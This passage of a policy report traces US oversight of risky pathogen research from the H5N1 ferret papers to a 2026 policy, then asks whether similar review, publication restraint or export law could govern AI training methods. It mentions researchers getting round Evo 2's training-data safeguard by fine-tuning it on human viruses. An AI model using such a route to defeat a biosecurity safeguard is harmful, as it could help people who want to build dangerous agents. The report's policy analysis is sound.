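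The US government set up an advisory board for biosecurity in 2005. According to the National Academies' *Dual Use Research of Concern in the Life Sciences* (2017), the board added "of concern" to the term "dual use research" in 2007 to stress that only a small set of experiments should raise significant issues.

### The dispute over two bird flu papers

The H5N1 bird flu virus has killed about half of the people with confirmed infections, but it rarely passes from one person to another. In 2011 two NIH-funded teams, led by Ron Fouchier in the Netherlands and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in the United States, altered the virus so that it spread through the air between ferrets, whose airways resemble those of humans. The teams wanted to learn which mutations might let H5N1 start a pandemic, so that people who track outbreaks could look for them.

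The advisory board saw the work only after both teams had written it up. In December 2011 it unanimously advised against publication unless the authors cut some details of their methods from the papers. It also wanted those details made available to researchers with a legitimate need for them. But the government had no power to enforce this advice, and NIH's director told the board that it had no authority to redact manuscripts. In March 2012, after seeing revised papers and more information, the board voted in favor of publishing both, unanimously for one and 12 to 6 for the other.

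By the time the board got involved, the dangerous viruses and the knowledge of how to make them already existed, so it could only argue about who should read the methods. That March, the government announced a policy to start review earlier. In April, it changed the board's charter so that the board would no longer review specific experiments.

### The rules since 2012

| Policy | What prompted it | What it covers | Who reviews |
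|---|---|---|---|
| 2012 | The H5N1 papers | 15 agents and toxins, 7 effects | The funding agency |
| 2014 | The need for review inside universities | The same | The institution, then the funder |
| 2017 | A funding pause after laboratory accidents | Work likely to create, transfer or use an enhanced pandemic germ | A group at the health department |
| 2024 | Gaps and overlaps in earlier rules | More agents, 9 effects, and any germ likely to become a pandemic threat | The institution and the funder, plus the department for the riskiest work |
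| 2026 | An executive order of May 2025 | 7 effects in any biological agent | The institution, a new national body and the funder |

The *United States Government Policy for Oversight of Life Sciences Dual Use Research* (2012) applied only to research that involved a listed agent and could produce a listed effect. The agents included Ebola virus, the anthrax bacterium and the 1918 influenza virus, and the effects were similar to the Fink committee's. The review's stated purposes were to reduce risks and to collect information for a better policy later. A 2014 policy then required universities and other institutions to set up their own review committees.

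In the summer of 2014, federal laboratories had a series of serious safety lapses. That October, the government paused funding for certain "gain-of-function" experiments, which could make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses spread more easily or cause worse disease. The pause ended in December 2017, when the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), NIH's parent department, adopted a framework for reviewing such proposals before funding them. An HHS group checks each proposal against eight criteria, but its recommendations don't bind the funding agency, according to The Hill's *HHS policy for monitoring gain-of-function virus research unclear, GAO says*.

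### How a project goes through review

The *United States Government Policy for Oversight of Dual Use Research of Concern* (2024) combined the earlier rules. Research falls into its first category if it involves a listed agent, experts reasonably anticipate one of nine listed effects, and someone could turn the results into a significant threat with little or no modification. A second, stricter category covers research on germs that could cause a pandemic, including work that makes them more transmissible or virulent in humans, helps them evade immunity, or brings back extinct ones.

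Suppose a university team had proposed the ferret experiments under this policy:

1. The lead researcher checks the plan against the lists. H5N1 is a listed agent and greater transmissibility is a listed effect, so the researcher notifies the university and the funder.
2. The funder judges the scientific merit. If it doesn't want to fund the project, nobody has to spend time on a risk review.
3. The university's review committee decides which category applies, and the funder checks its decision. These experiments would probably fall into the stricter one.
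4. The committee and the researcher weigh the risks against the benefits and draft a mitigation plan. The plan might change the experiment, strengthen containment, test whether existing drugs work on the altered virus, or limit how the team communicates its results.
5. Experts at the department review the assessment and the plan. They must confirm, among other things, that no safer method could answer the question equally well and that the benefits to society justify the risks. (In the first category, the funder does this itself.)
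6. A senior official decides whether to fund the work. The team can't start the experiments in question until the funder approves the plan.
7. If a covered result turns up unexpectedly during other work, the researcher must stop, tell the funder and the university, and go through the same assessment.

The target for the federal part of the review is 90 days after the risk assessment arrives.

Everything before step 7 relies on a forecast. An effect is "reasonably anticipated" if experts in the field would expect it with a "non-trivial likelihood". They don't have to be confident that it will happen, but results that are technically possible and highly unlikely don't count. The policy doesn't define "non-trivial" with a number, so one expert could treat a 5% chance as non-trivial and another could dismiss it. Still, the definition was an improvement. In January 2023, Congress's audit office,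 GAO, had asked HHS to develop a standard for "reasonably anticipated" so that agencies would apply it consistently, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Improved Oversight of Pathogen Research*.

The first step probably matters most. Later reviewers are better placed to be impartial, but they may never see a project if its leader doesn't flag it. Funders can ask about unflagged proposals, but only if they notice them.

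### When the forecast fails

The best-known contested case is an NIH grant to EcoHealth Alliance, a New York nonprofit, for research on bat coronaviruses that included work in Wuhan, China. NIH didn't refer the project for department-level review because it didn't expect the planned hybrid viruses to become more dangerous to people. As a precaution, it told EcoHealth to stop and report if a hybrid grew more than ten times as well as the original virus.

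In one experiment, mice infected with a hybrid virus became sicker than mice infected with the original. NIH called this result unexpected and said in 2021 that EcoHealth had failed to report it promptly, which EcoHealth disputed. NIH also said these viruses were too different from the one that causes COVID-19 to have turned into it. The case is a fair test of step 7, because the safeguard for surprises depended on the same people whose forecast had been wrong. The mousepox experiment had also surprised its researchers.

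Other disputes concern who funded the research. In 2022 Boston University researchers put the spike protein of the Omicron variant onto an early strain of the COVID-19 virus. An NIH official said the team hadn't told the agency about the experiments. The university replied that it hadn't needed to, because it had paid for them itself. The local biosafety committee had approved the work, but no federal reviewer had considered whether it should happen.

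The federal rules are mostly conditions on grants, so companies and private institutes that take no federal money can ignore them. Separate laws, however, control who may possess the most dangerous germs. The 2024 policy also asked institutions with some federal funding to review their privately funded projects.

The American rules also don't cover research abroad unless the United States funds it, as it did for Fouchier's team. The Fink committee warned in 2004 that a purely American system would ultimately give little protection. Fewer than 25 countries have formal oversight of such research, according to *The Biosecurity Blind Spot* (Sharma, Singh and colleagues, 2026).

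### Very few projects reached the top

GAO's *High Risk Research* (2026) reports that NIH referred four projects for department-level review between 2018 and July 2025. Three went ahead after changes, and the fourth received no funding. According to the same report, from December 2017 to June 2024 NIH supported about 200 to 300 proposals and projects a year that involved the 15 agents and toxins on the older list.

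These numbers don't measure the same thing, since most work on a listed germ doesn't make it more dangerous. But four projects in more than seven years is still very few. Such research may be rare, or researchers may avoid the review. An NIH institute lets applicants remove or redesign the work that would need department-level review, and projects made safer in this way aren't counted among the four. Reviewers may also miss many cases. According to Atanda and colleagues, the advisory board concluded in 2023 that the policies captured only a small fraction of the relevant work. They add that slow and opaque reviews help explain why so little research goes through the process.

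Outsiders can't easily tell which explanation is right. GAO found that HHS agencies send the White House details about risky projects and the precautions taken, but don't publish most of those details. It recommended that they publish more, and HHS neither agreed nor disagreed. According to the National Academies, no agency had reported using voluntary redaction under the 2012 policy by June 2017, which suggests that reviewers rarely use their strongest options. But all four projects that reached the department either changed or lost funding, so review at that stage was clearly more than a formality.

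Reviewers also have to weigh benefits that experts disagree about. GAO interviewed eight specialists on gain-of-function research. Seven said it had advanced scientific knowledge of germs, although one of them called the advances only incremental. They split four to four on whether it had helped produce vaccines and treatments. Seven agreed that the research can be dangerous, while one thought others had overstated the risks.

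None of the published sources that GAO examined identified an outbreak definitely caused by such research. But one of the eight specialists considered it proven "beyond a reasonable doubt" that such research had caused COVID-19. If experts can't agree on what the research has achieved or what harm it has done, counting reviews won't show whether the review system works. At most, one can say that the system changed a few risky projects and probably discouraged some others.

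### The 2026 policy

The 2024 policy was due to take effect on 6 May 2025. The day before, President Trump signed Executive Order 14292, which directed the White House science office to revise or replace the policy within 120 days, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety*. The National Academies say the order rescinded the policy. In June 2025 NIH suspended funding for what the order called dangerous gain-of-function research. The White House approved the replacement on 20 July 2026, more than ten months late, and published it eight days later.

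The U.S. Government's *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) bans federal funding for research with any biological agent that "seeks, achieves, or has a substantial risk of achieving" one of seven outcomes and could have serious consequences for society. The outcomes are:

- making the agent more harmful;
- weakening immunity or vaccines against it;
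- helping it resist treatment or escape detection;
- making it more stable or better at spreading;
- changing which hosts or tissues it infects;
- making its hosts more susceptible;
- creating or reviving an extinct or eradicated agent.

These are close to the effects listed in the 2012 policy, but that policy only required review. The ban also covers mirror organisms, which are hypothetical microbes built from mirror images of life's natural molecules. Immune systems might not recognise them. A separate ban applies to research in countries of concern, or with institutions or people of concern abroad.

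Borderline projects, which could lead to one of the seven outcomes, still need review. A new independent body has to confirm that the ban doesn't cover such a project before an agency can fund it. The body should normally answer within 90 days, or within 30 for urgent cases.

Several changes address known weaknesses of the old system. The review body must publish a report each year. It may audit up to a quarter of researchers' declarations that their work is not dangerous, so it no longer has to rely entirely on their honesty and judgement. Researchers whose work may qualify as dangerous must stop at once and notify the funder within 24 hours. An institution that violates the rules can lose its current funding and up to five years of future federal funding for the life sciences.

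Under the 2024 policy, the mitigation plan set out how a team could do risky work safely, but now it must ensure that the team doesn't do the banned work at all.

The biggest change is that the list of agents is gone. A list misses new threats, but researchers can quickly see from it what is exempt. The 2024 policy, for example, explicitly left the tuberculosis bacterium out of its first category. About half of the 40 projects the government suspended in 2025 involved tuberculosis, which spreads slowly and is treatable, according to 虎嗅网's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), a report on a Chinese news site. Some of the suspended projects were antibody studies with no direct connection to a germ.

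The same report quotes two critics. The Stanford epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch, who has long wanted stricter oversight, thinks the policy could prove too loose or too strict in practice. Gigi Gronvall, a biosecurity expert at Johns Hopkins, thinks it is meant to discourage all infectious disease research. SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* (2026) also says some supporters of tighter rules worry about vague wording.

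The text gives them grounds for concern. It bans the seven outcomes outright, but a footnote calls for weighing the possible benefits for medical countermeasures against the possible harm. A researcher could read the footnote as an exception or as an explanation of how to apply the ban. The text again gives no number to separate work with "a substantial risk of achieving" an outcome, which is banned, from work that "could potentially result in" it, which is reviewed.

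Private research remains mostly outside the system. Institutions with federal funding must report their privately funded gain-of-function work once a year, but according to the policy, stopping that work altogether would require further legislation.

The policy set deadlines of 18 October 2026 for creating the review body and mid-January 2027 for setting up committees at every institution that receives federal life sciences money. The 2025 suspension stays in force until the agencies have issued their guidance and the new reviews are running.

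### Research on a computer

Earlier rules concentrated on laboratories where people handle germs, because a design for a new virus can't infect anyone while it exists only as a file. The 2024 policy only encouraged institutions to review computer models that could directly enable the design of a dangerous agent. The 2026 policy exempts purely computational research from the ban, even software that designs new biological agents, unless a foreign entity of concern is involved. Review begins when someone proposes to make the design in a laboratory. The White House will convene a group to monitor developments in AI and biology. Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026) notes that the policy does not ban AI in hazardous projects.

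Some evidence supports waiting until the laboratory stage. Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares (2026), in *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity*, describe a randomised study of 153 people in which access to language models didn't significantly improve novices' ability to complete laboratory tasks related to making viruses. In another study, novices with language models were about four times as accurate on digital tasks as those with only the internet. Laboratory skill was thus still a barrier, at least for beginners using the models of 2025.

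But a design tool can spread worldwide before anyone applies for a grant to use it. Chan and colleagues cite a count of 1,107 AI-enabled biology tools in 76 countries. Of the tools that a closer assessment classified as potentially dangerous, 61.5% were fully open source. Safeguards built into such tools can also fail. The developers of Evo 2, a model trained on DNA, left viruses that infect humans out of its training data. Other researchers then trained it further on 110 such viruses, which gave it a modest ability to identify variants of the COVID-19 virus that evade immunity.

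The National Academies' *Disseminating In Silico and Computational Biological Research* (2025) summarises an April 2025 workshop where about 250 people discussed these problems. ("In silico" means on a computer.) Participants noted that it is hard to predict from a general tool's stated purpose how others will use it. A model that predicts what proteins do could help a vaccine designer or someone who wants to build a weapon. Two harmless-looking results can also be dangerous when combined. Because nobody can recall a model or dataset after its release, many participants wanted risk assessments early in a project and again at later stages.

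Individual workshop participants favoured a tiered system, in which most work would proceed freely and only the riskiest would face closer checks or restricted access. Some suggested "if-then" commitments, which specify in advance what restrictions will follow if a tool gains a certain ability. The workshop didn't adopt any of these ideas as recommendations.

Sharma and colleagues tried an easier way to find risky work after researchers had made it public. They collected 52,713 preprints (papers posted before journal review) from the biology server bioRxiv for 2024 and 2025. They searched the titles and abstracts for keywords related to dangerous agents, techniques and policy, and kept 2,361 papers. They then had a language model, GPT-4.1, score the 1,000 most recent of these from 0 to 5 on each of 17 criteria. Nine criteria covered dual-use concerns, three covered pandemic germs and five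 covered sensitive practical details. The model scored each paper three times, with the criteria in a different order each time, and the team flagged a paper if its average on any criterion was at least 3.

The model flagged 232 of the 1,000 papers. If it flagged the same share of all 2,361, the total would be about 550, or 1% of the original collection. The model also flagged a separate 2026 preprint about how bat coronaviruses could spread to people, although that research has a legitimate public health goal. As a check, the team scored 500 bioRxiv papers that the keyword filter had rejected and 500 random papers from a server for physics, mathematics and computer science. Both groups scored close to zero.

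That check shows that the method can separate papers about dangerous germs from unrelated ones, but not that it can pick out the dangerous papers among those about germs, which is much harder. GPT-4.1 gave the filtered papers an average score of 1.16, while an open-weight model gave them 0.19. GPT-4.1's repeated scores were consistent enough for even tentative conclusions on only 8 of the 17 criteria. The paper also labels some criteria inconsistently. No large group of human experts checked the flags, so nobody knows how many of the 232 would worry a biosecurity specialist.

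For now, such a screen could at most suggest which papers a person should read. It would also miss some of the newest risks, because its keyword filter depends on familiar names. A paper on a protein newly invented by an AI model may not mention any listed germ.

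## Would research-of-concern review suit AI research?

Only part of the life-science review system would suit AI research. Asking about misuse before a project starts makes sense in any field. But the American rules for biology work mainly through government grants and a short list of dangerous results, and neither fits AI training methods well.

### What the proposals would review

Brenneis (2025) argues in *Assessing dual use risks in AI research* that safeguards have to begin early in the research process because AI is so difficult to govern. Brenneis also worked with Heinrichs, Ergin Aslan and colleagues (2025) on *Guideline on dual use and misuse of research*, written for the German ethics committees that advise researchers on dual use risks.

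*Dual Use Concerns of Generative AI and Large Language Models* (Grinbaum and Adomaitis, 2023) proposes classifying research on powerful generative AI as dual-use research of concern. It rewrites the seven criteria that the US biosecurity advisory board adopted in 2007 to fit language models.

| Biological research that… | Version for language models |
|---|---|
| makes a germ or toxin more harmful | helps people produce disinformation, deepfakes or cyberattacks |
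| disrupts immunity or vaccines | outpaces watermarks, fact-checking and other countermeasures |
| helps a germ resist treatment or escape detection | leads to behaviour that is hard to predict or detect |
| helps a germ spread | disguises malicious code, or produces text faster than people can check it |
| changes which hosts a germ infects | becomes cheap enough for many more people to misuse |
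| makes a population more susceptible | makes people and professions dependent on AI |
| creates a new germ or revives an extinct one | produces unplanned abilities that cause new kinds of harm |

Most experiments on germs do none of the things in the left column, so the biological list covers only a small group of them. But almost any improvement in language models makes them cheaper, more persuasive or better at writing code, so nearly every paper on training would meet at least one of the AI criteria. Grinbaum and Adomaitis conclude that research on language models in general qualifies, which doesn't help a reviewer who has to find 10 important papers among 10,000.

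A list for training methods could name narrower results that a reviewer can recognise from a description, such as training across scattered sites or long reasoning that a model doesn't write out. Gains in capability are harder to list, because people who improve a general method usually have no particular dangerous skill in mind. DeepSeek's researchers were trying to reduce the computing needed to train a model on mathematics, whereas the bird flu teams knew they were trying to make a virus spread through the air.

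The paper's practical recommendations mostly concern finished models. Grinbaum and Adomaitis want developers to test models for deliberate abuse and unintended harm, publish the results, and put hidden watermarks in machine-written text. Only their advice to check the training data concerns a training method. They suggest that voluntary commitments or an industry body might be enough, without a regulator. Much of the benefit they expect is political, since the label would show that governments take language models seriously. They admit that the biosecurity board's guidelines had little lasting effect on science, partly because biologists couldn't apply phrases such as "highly unlikely but still credible".

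### Who would have to file

American biologists submit their work for review because their government grants depend on it. Grinbaum and Adomaitis concede that AI lacks this means of enforcement, since private companies pay for most of the leading work. A condition on American grants would not have applied to OpenAI or DeepSeek, but it would apply to a university group that used public money to reproduce their results.

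In Germany, committees review risky research in all fields, including AI, but they only advise. *Scientific Freedom and Security Interests in Times of Geopolitical Polarisation* (Fritsch and Krätzner-Ebert, 2024) reports that at least 122 of these committees serve more than 300 research institutions. Germany's main research funder also asks applicants who see a direct danger of serious misuse to weigh the risks against the benefits. Between 2016 and 2023, the committees discussed at least 124 cases and gave nine clearly negative opinions.

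That is about one case per committee in eight years. Fritsch and Krätzner-Ebert take it as a sign that worrying research is rare in universities, which may be right. But a committee with so few cases can't build up much experience, and Fritsch and Krätzner-Ebert add that institutions often have no way to keep the expertise they gain. When some members of the national committee that supports this system practised on an AI case, they chose a drug-discovery program that other researchers had used to identify thousands of highly toxic molecules within hours. The danger in that case is obvious to a chemist, but it wouldn't be with a new training algorithm. The Leopoldina, Germany's academy of sciences, says the national committee's mandate now runs until 2030.

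Ordinary university ethics panels are probably less suited to the task. A study covered in Times Higher Education's *Ethics committees ‘struggling to deal with’ AI research* (2022) found them unfit to review AI research because they still focus on participants' consent and privacy. *A Framework for Reviewing Dual Use Research* (2021) argues that they shouldn't carry the responsibility alone, since harm is hard to predict for most research.

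China has shown that a government can regulate research at private laboratories without giving them grants. Its 2023 research ethics rules, translated in CSET's *(Trial) Measures for Science and Technology Ethics Reviews*, put AI models that can manipulate public opinion on the same list as genetic engineering of human germ cells. In April 2026, ten government agencies added trial rules for AI alone, translated in Geopolitechs' *China Issues New Rules on AI Ethics Review and Support*. These rules apply to companies as well as universities.

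Under these rules, the leader of a project that may pose ethical risks must apply to the organisation's ethics committee, or to an outside service centre, before work starts. The application must describe "the algorithm mechanisms and principles to be adopted", along with the data, the planned tests, the expected uses and the risks. The committee normally has 30 days to approve the project, ask for changes or refuse. In most cases, it then checks approved projects at least once a year.

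Of the rules in force that the sources on AI ethics describe, China's trial rules come closest to reviewing methods, but they would probably let most new training methods through. The review committee considers social benefit, fairness, control, transparency, accountability and privacy, but no criterion specifically covers how capable the resulting models might become. Some projects also need a second review by outside experts. Digital Watch's *China sets trial ethics rules for AI science and technology activities* describes the list that triggers this review, which covers kinds of systems, such as those that strongly influence people's behaviour or emotions, and not ways of training them. A team with a new kind of reinforcement learning for mathematics could reasonably say that its project poses no unusual ethical risk.

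Enforcement may also be weak. A company's own committee can do the first review, and the rules contain no penalties of their own, as SESEC's *China Issues New Regulations on AI Ethics Review for Responsible Development* points out. Violators can be punished only under existing laws, such as those on cybersecurity and data.

### Containment, cost and the size of the field

A training method is text and code, so anyone who has read it can take it elsewhere, whereas a dangerous germ can stay in a sealed laboratory while reviewers decide what to do. Wasil, Siegmann and colleagues stress in *Publication Policies and Model-Sharing Decisions* that a laboratory can always publish later but can never take a publication back, which is a reason to wait when the risk is unclear. They think, for example, that publishing the 2022 finding about the best balance between model size and training data may have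 increased the number of groups able to build powerful language models, even though the finding had no harmful use of its own.

AI is easier to review in another respect. The altered bird flu virus was dangerous as soon as it existed and could have spread by itself, whereas a training method can't hurt anyone until someone uses it to train a model. Reviewers therefore get a second chance at review when a developer plans a large training run, though this helps little when post-training is as cheap as it was for Muennighoff and colleagues.

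The number of papers is a further obstacle. NeurIPS, one of the largest AI conferences, received more than 21,000 papers in 2025, while NIH supported only a few hundred proposals and projects a year on listed germs. Reviewing every AI paper would take far more experts than biosecurity has ever had. If the review covered only the largest training runs, it would involve a handful of companies, fewer than the institutions that NIH's reviewers deal with.

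### What AI researchers have tried

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that wrote unusually fluent text. The company worried about fake news and fake reviews, so it first released only a small version and called its plan "an experiment in responsible disclosure". In August two master's students at Brown University published their own version of the full model. *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (Shevlane and Dafoe, 2020) reports that the students wanted to show that a malicious group could do the same and that withholding the model was futile. By November OpenAI had seen no strong evidence of misuse, and it released the full model.

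The nine-month delay may have prevented some harm, or there may have been little harm to prevent. Either way, OpenAI was reviewing a trained model. It held back the larger sets of weights, the training code and the data, but its paper described the method, and the students could work from that description. A year later, OpenAI again published a paper, this time on GPT-3, and never released the weights. Wasil and colleagues think GPT-3 still helped similar models appear sooner, partly because it revealed technical insights. In 2026, developers still release some models in stages or to selected users first, and they base those decisions mainly on tests of the finished model.

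NeurIPS tried a different approach in 2020, when it required every paper to include a statement about its good and bad effects on society. *Unpacking the Expressed Consequences of AI Research in Broader Impact Statements* (Nanayakkara, Hullman and Diakopoulos, 2021) examines a sample of these statements, which varied in how specific they were and covered topics such as bias, privacy, jobs and the environment. *AI Ethics Statements* (Ashurst, Hine and colleagues, 2022) collects all the statements and concludes that authors need clearer guidance and better incentives.

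By then the conference had dropped the compulsory statement. Since 2021 it has instead used a checklist that asks authors whether they discuss possible harm. The guidance says that authors should mention a direct path to misuse, such as using better image generators to make deepfakes, but that they don't need to point out that a generic algorithm for optimising neural networks could help someone train a deepfake model faster. Most papers on training methods can use that exception. A separate question about safeguards covers the release of risky data and models, but not methods.

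The Partnership on AI, a nonprofit that brings together companies and research groups, published six recommendations on responsible publication in 2021. It asked research leaders to consider harmful consequences earlier in a project, and it asked conferences to set up a separate review for risky papers. These are sensible ideas, but following them is voluntary.

The Partnership also noted that someone who finds a flaw in Windows can tell Microsoft before telling the public, but someone who finds a way to make realistic fake video has no such company to warn, because the weakness is in human eyesight. For a new training method, a government testing body such as the UK's AI Security Institute could be the one to warn, since it could start preparing tests.

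Scientists also want credit for their discoveries, and secrecy can deny them that. Wasil and colleagues suggest that laboratories store sensitive findings in private, time-stamped repositories so researchers can later prove who was first. They also suggest that each company have an internal board of safety and security staff and require a questionnaire about catastrophic risk before each publication. Companies could adopt these measures now. The Partnership warns, though, that a company might use "responsible publication" as cover for protecting its intellectual property, and an outsider would have trouble telling the two apart.

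Stanford University came closest to the life-science model by tying review to funding. Applicants to one of its large AI grant programmes received no money until they had described how their project could harm society and what they would do about it, and had discussed this with a faculty panel. *Ethics and Society Review* (Bernstein, Levi and colleagues, 2021) reports that the panel reviewed 41 proposals in the first year, and that 58% of the researchers surveyed felt the process had influenced the design of their project. The survey was small, with a confidence interval from 37% to 77%, and relied on self-reports. Still, this is better evidence than exists for the conference statements, and Stanford kept the scheme after the trial. The scheme works because the university controls the grants, so a company that pays for its own research couldn't copy it directly.

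### Does publication help defenders?

Some researchers oppose holding anything back because they think publication makes people safer. They borrow the argument from computer security. When someone reveals a flaw in a program, its maker can often write a fix within weeks and send it to every user, and attackers might have found the flaw anyway. The team that built Grover, a model designed to write fake news, used this reasoning to justify publishing its work.

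Shevlane and Dafoe doubt that the argument carries over to AI. They ask whether attackers and defenders would have had the knowledge anyway, and whether each group can use it. For defenders, it also matters whether a fix exists and how hard it is to spread. In one of their cases, criminals used artificial speech to imitate a chief executive on the telephone. The attack worked because people recognise each other by voice, which a software update can't change. Automatic detection helps only partly. After Grover's team filtered out the fakes its detector caught, the remaining ones were harder to detect.

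They tentatively conclude that publishing AI research harms security more than it helps in a significant fraction of cases, and that this happens more often than in computer security. They consider only deliberate misuse and leave out the other benefits of open science, so this isn't a complete case for secrecy.

Most of their AI examples are tools that imitate people. A training method gives defenders even less useful information. A paper on a fake-news generator at least shows social media companies what the fakes look like, but DeepSeek's formula contains no attack, so nobody could have prepared a specific defence after reading it. Its effect on security depends on the models people train with it, and those models can help a company find flaws in its own software or help a criminal exploit them.

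Shevlane and Dafoe expect publication to matter most to people who are skilled enough to use an idea but not to discover it. Insights help the more skilled of these people, code helps the less skilled, and weights help those who can't afford the training. By March 2025 reasoning training was public in all three forms. Large software companies, which do much of the defending, could already pay to use o1, so the publications probably helped DeepSeek's followers more than they helped defenders. The publications also gave safety researchers reasoning models to retrain, as Anwar and colleagues did when they restored some of a model's readability.

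The case for openness is stronger when a method makes models harder to inspect, because outsiders can object early. Safety researchers objected to GPT-6 Astra as soon as the press described its architecture. A confidential notice to a regulator would keep the method from competitors, but it would also exclude most of the people who objected.

Shevlane and Dafoe also advise against judging papers one at a time. Some critics of OpenAI's caution argued that GPT-2's text was too hard to steer to be useful for propaganda, but text from later models soon started to become easier to steer. A reviewer should therefore consider the whole family of methods that a paper could lead to. In February 2024, that approach would have given DeepSeek's formula a better chance of a close look, although many other papers on reinforcement learning for language models would have needed one too.

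They also reject the excuse that somebody else will soon publish the same thing, and say researchers should ask what decision they would want the whole field to make. That is a good rule for a profession, but a national regulator can't rely on it, because researchers in other countries may decide differently.

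## Can a government restrict a training method by law?

A government can restrict the use of a training method much more easily than it can stop people from writing about the method. The United States has several legal tools for keeping knowledge secret, but they work poorly once the knowledge is public. A general ban on publishing new training methods would probably fail in an American court. European law leaves somewhat more room for such a ban, and China already makes companies register some AI technology before exporting it.

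### Four American tools

| Tool | What it covers | How it takes effect | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atomic Energy Act | Nuclear weapons and nuclear materials | Automatically, as soon as the information exists | Everything else |
| Invention Secrecy Act | Inventions in patent applications | A defence agency asks the patent office for an order | Inventions that nobody tries to patent |
| Export licence | Listed goods, software and technical know-how | The exporter applies before sending it abroad | Published information |
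| Deemed-export rule | Listed know-how and source code shared inside the United States | The employer applies before telling a foreign colleague | Published information, and colleagues with permanent residence |

The Atomic Energy Act, which Congress passed in 1946 and rewrote in 1954, makes information about the design of nuclear weapons or the production of their materials secret from the start, even if a private citizen works it out at home. The information stays secret until the government releases it. Lawyers call it "born secret" because no official has to classify it, as one does for most government secrets. Passing it on can be a crime, and the government can ask a judge to forbid publication.

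In *Governing AI R&D* (2025), a study of how American courts might treat limits on AI, Mark and Scher see the Act as a precedent for classifying AI research. MIRI, where Scher works, calls the study a starting point for future work and also lists it under its main author, Mark, as *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025).

Mark and Scher recount that Leo Szilard and other physicists began withholding papers on nuclear research by early 1940, before any law required it. One unpublished result showed that graphite would make an excellent moderator, the material that slows neutrons in a reactor so that a chain reaction can continue. German scientists made the same measurement, got it wrong and turned to heavy water, which they could never get enough of. Historians still debate how much that error mattered, but the case suggests that withholding one result can sometimes slow a rival for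 years. The secrecy also depended on a small group of people who knew each other and feared the same enemy.

A born-secret rule for AI would have to define what is secret. Nuclear weapons design is a narrow subject, and in 1946 most of the experts worked for the government. A definition that covered better ways to train general-purpose models would include the ordinary work of thousands of people at companies and universities, many of them outside the United States.

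Under the Invention Secrecy Act of 1951, the patent office shows sensitive applications to defence agencies. If an agency thinks that publication would harm national security, the office withholds the patent and orders the inventor to keep the invention secret. The order lasts a year, and the government can renew it. The inventor can claim compensation. In recent years more than 5,000 orders have been in force at a time. In 1978 George Davida, a computer scientist in Wisconsin, received one for an encryption device, but the government withdrew the order within months after academics protested. A company that keeps its training methods as trade secrets never files an application, so this law would not cover the most important methods.

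Export controls reach further because they cover know-how as well as goods. A company checks whether its technology is on the Commerce Department's list and whether the destination requires a licence. If it needs a licence, it applies and waits for a decision. Under the deemed-export rule, explaining listed technology to a foreigner in the United States counts as exporting it to that person's home country. If the department listed a secret training method and required a licence for China, a San Francisco company would need a licence before explaining the method to a Chinese employee on a work visa, even in an informal conversation.

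Of the four tools, export controls deal most directly with knowledge that moves with staff. But they generally don't apply to information that is already public, and they exempt much university research that scientists intend to publish. If export controls had covered training methods in 2024, OpenAI might have needed a licence to explain o1 to some of its own staff, while anyone could have read DeepSeek's formula online.

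### The hydrogen bomb article

In 1979 *The Progressive*, a small political magazine in Wisconsin, planned to print "The H-Bomb Secret", an article by Howard Morland. Morland had little scientific training and no access to classified papers, but he had worked out the basic design of a hydrogen bomb from published material, interviews and tours of weapons plants. He wanted to show that official secrecy mostly kept citizens out of the debate.

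The government learned of the draft and went to court, arguing that the information was born secret even if every piece came from a public source. In March, federal judge Robert Warren forbade publication. He accepted that nobody could build a hydrogen bomb from the article alone, but thought it might help a medium-sized country build one faster. He weighed the damage to free speech if he wrongly ruled against the magazine against the possibility that wrongly ruling for it could contribute to nuclear war.

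The order held for about six months. Meanwhile, other people searched for the same information, and a researcher found bomb-design reports on the open shelves of the Los Alamos laboratory's library, where officials had put them by mistake. Charles Hansen, a programmer who collected material on nuclear weapons, then described the design in a letter to a senator and sent copies to newspapers. On 16 September, the Madison *Press Connection* printed the letter. The government dropped its case the next day, and *The Progressive* published the article that autumn.

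No higher court ruled on the order, so the born-secret rule still stands and Warren's decision doesn't bind other judges. Mark and Scher call the case the only one in which a court has directly addressed born secrets.

The case shows two problems with restricting a training method this way. A court order binds only the people it names, and others can find the same idea, as Hansen did. Going to court also told everyone that Morland's article was probably close to the truth, and a regulator that publicly announced a review of a training method would give rivals a similar hint. Making a hydrogen bomb also takes rare materials and large factories, so losing the secret didn't enable many others to build one, but someone who learns a cheap post-training method can download a base model and rent chips the same day.

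### Encryption in the 1990s

Until the end of 1996, the United States treated most encryption software as a weapon for export purposes. In 1991 the American programmer Phil Zimmermann released PGP, a free program for encrypting e-mail, and copies soon spread abroad over the internet. Prosecutors investigated him for about three years and closed the case in 1996 without charges.

The rules treated print and software differently. In 1994 the State Department told an engineer, Philip Karn, that anyone could export a textbook on cryptography, but that exporting a floppy disk of source code printed in the same book required a licence. PGP's supporters took advantage of this by printing the program's code in books. In 1997 volunteers in Europe scanned the pages of a new version and turned them back into working software.

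Daniel Bernstein, then a graduate student at Berkeley, wanted to publish a paper and source code for Snuffle, an encryption method he had written. The State Department said he needed an arms-export licence. Bernstein sued in 1995, arguing that this requirement was a prior restraint, and won in the district court. In 1999 a panel of the federal appeals court agreed by two votes to one. It objected that the rules gave officials almost unlimited discretion, set no firm deadline and provided no proper court review. The full appeals court then agreed to rehear the case, which set the panel's opinion aside, and the government relaxed its rules before the court ruled again.

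Under the rules of January 2000, people could post most public encryption source code online if they notified the government and gave it a copy of the code or the web address. The dispute therefore ended with a rule much like the weak form of method review, requiring notification but not approval.

The controls did have an effect while they lasted. American companies sold foreign customers web browsers with 40-bit encryption keys, while American customers could get 128-bit keys. Each extra bit doubles the number of keys an attacker may have to try, so there are 2^88 (about 3 × 10^26) times as many 128-bit keys as 40-bit keys. In 1995 a French student broke a 40-bit key in about eight days using other people's idle computers. In 2015, after the rules had ended, researchers found that many websites still accepted the weak keys and that attackers could exploit this against modern browsers.

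So the government could slow big companies that sold products openly and had a lot to lose, but it couldn't contain a method that one person could write down. If it required licences for training methods, it would probably similarly find that hosted training services complied while published recipes spread anyway.

### Papers, code and training runs

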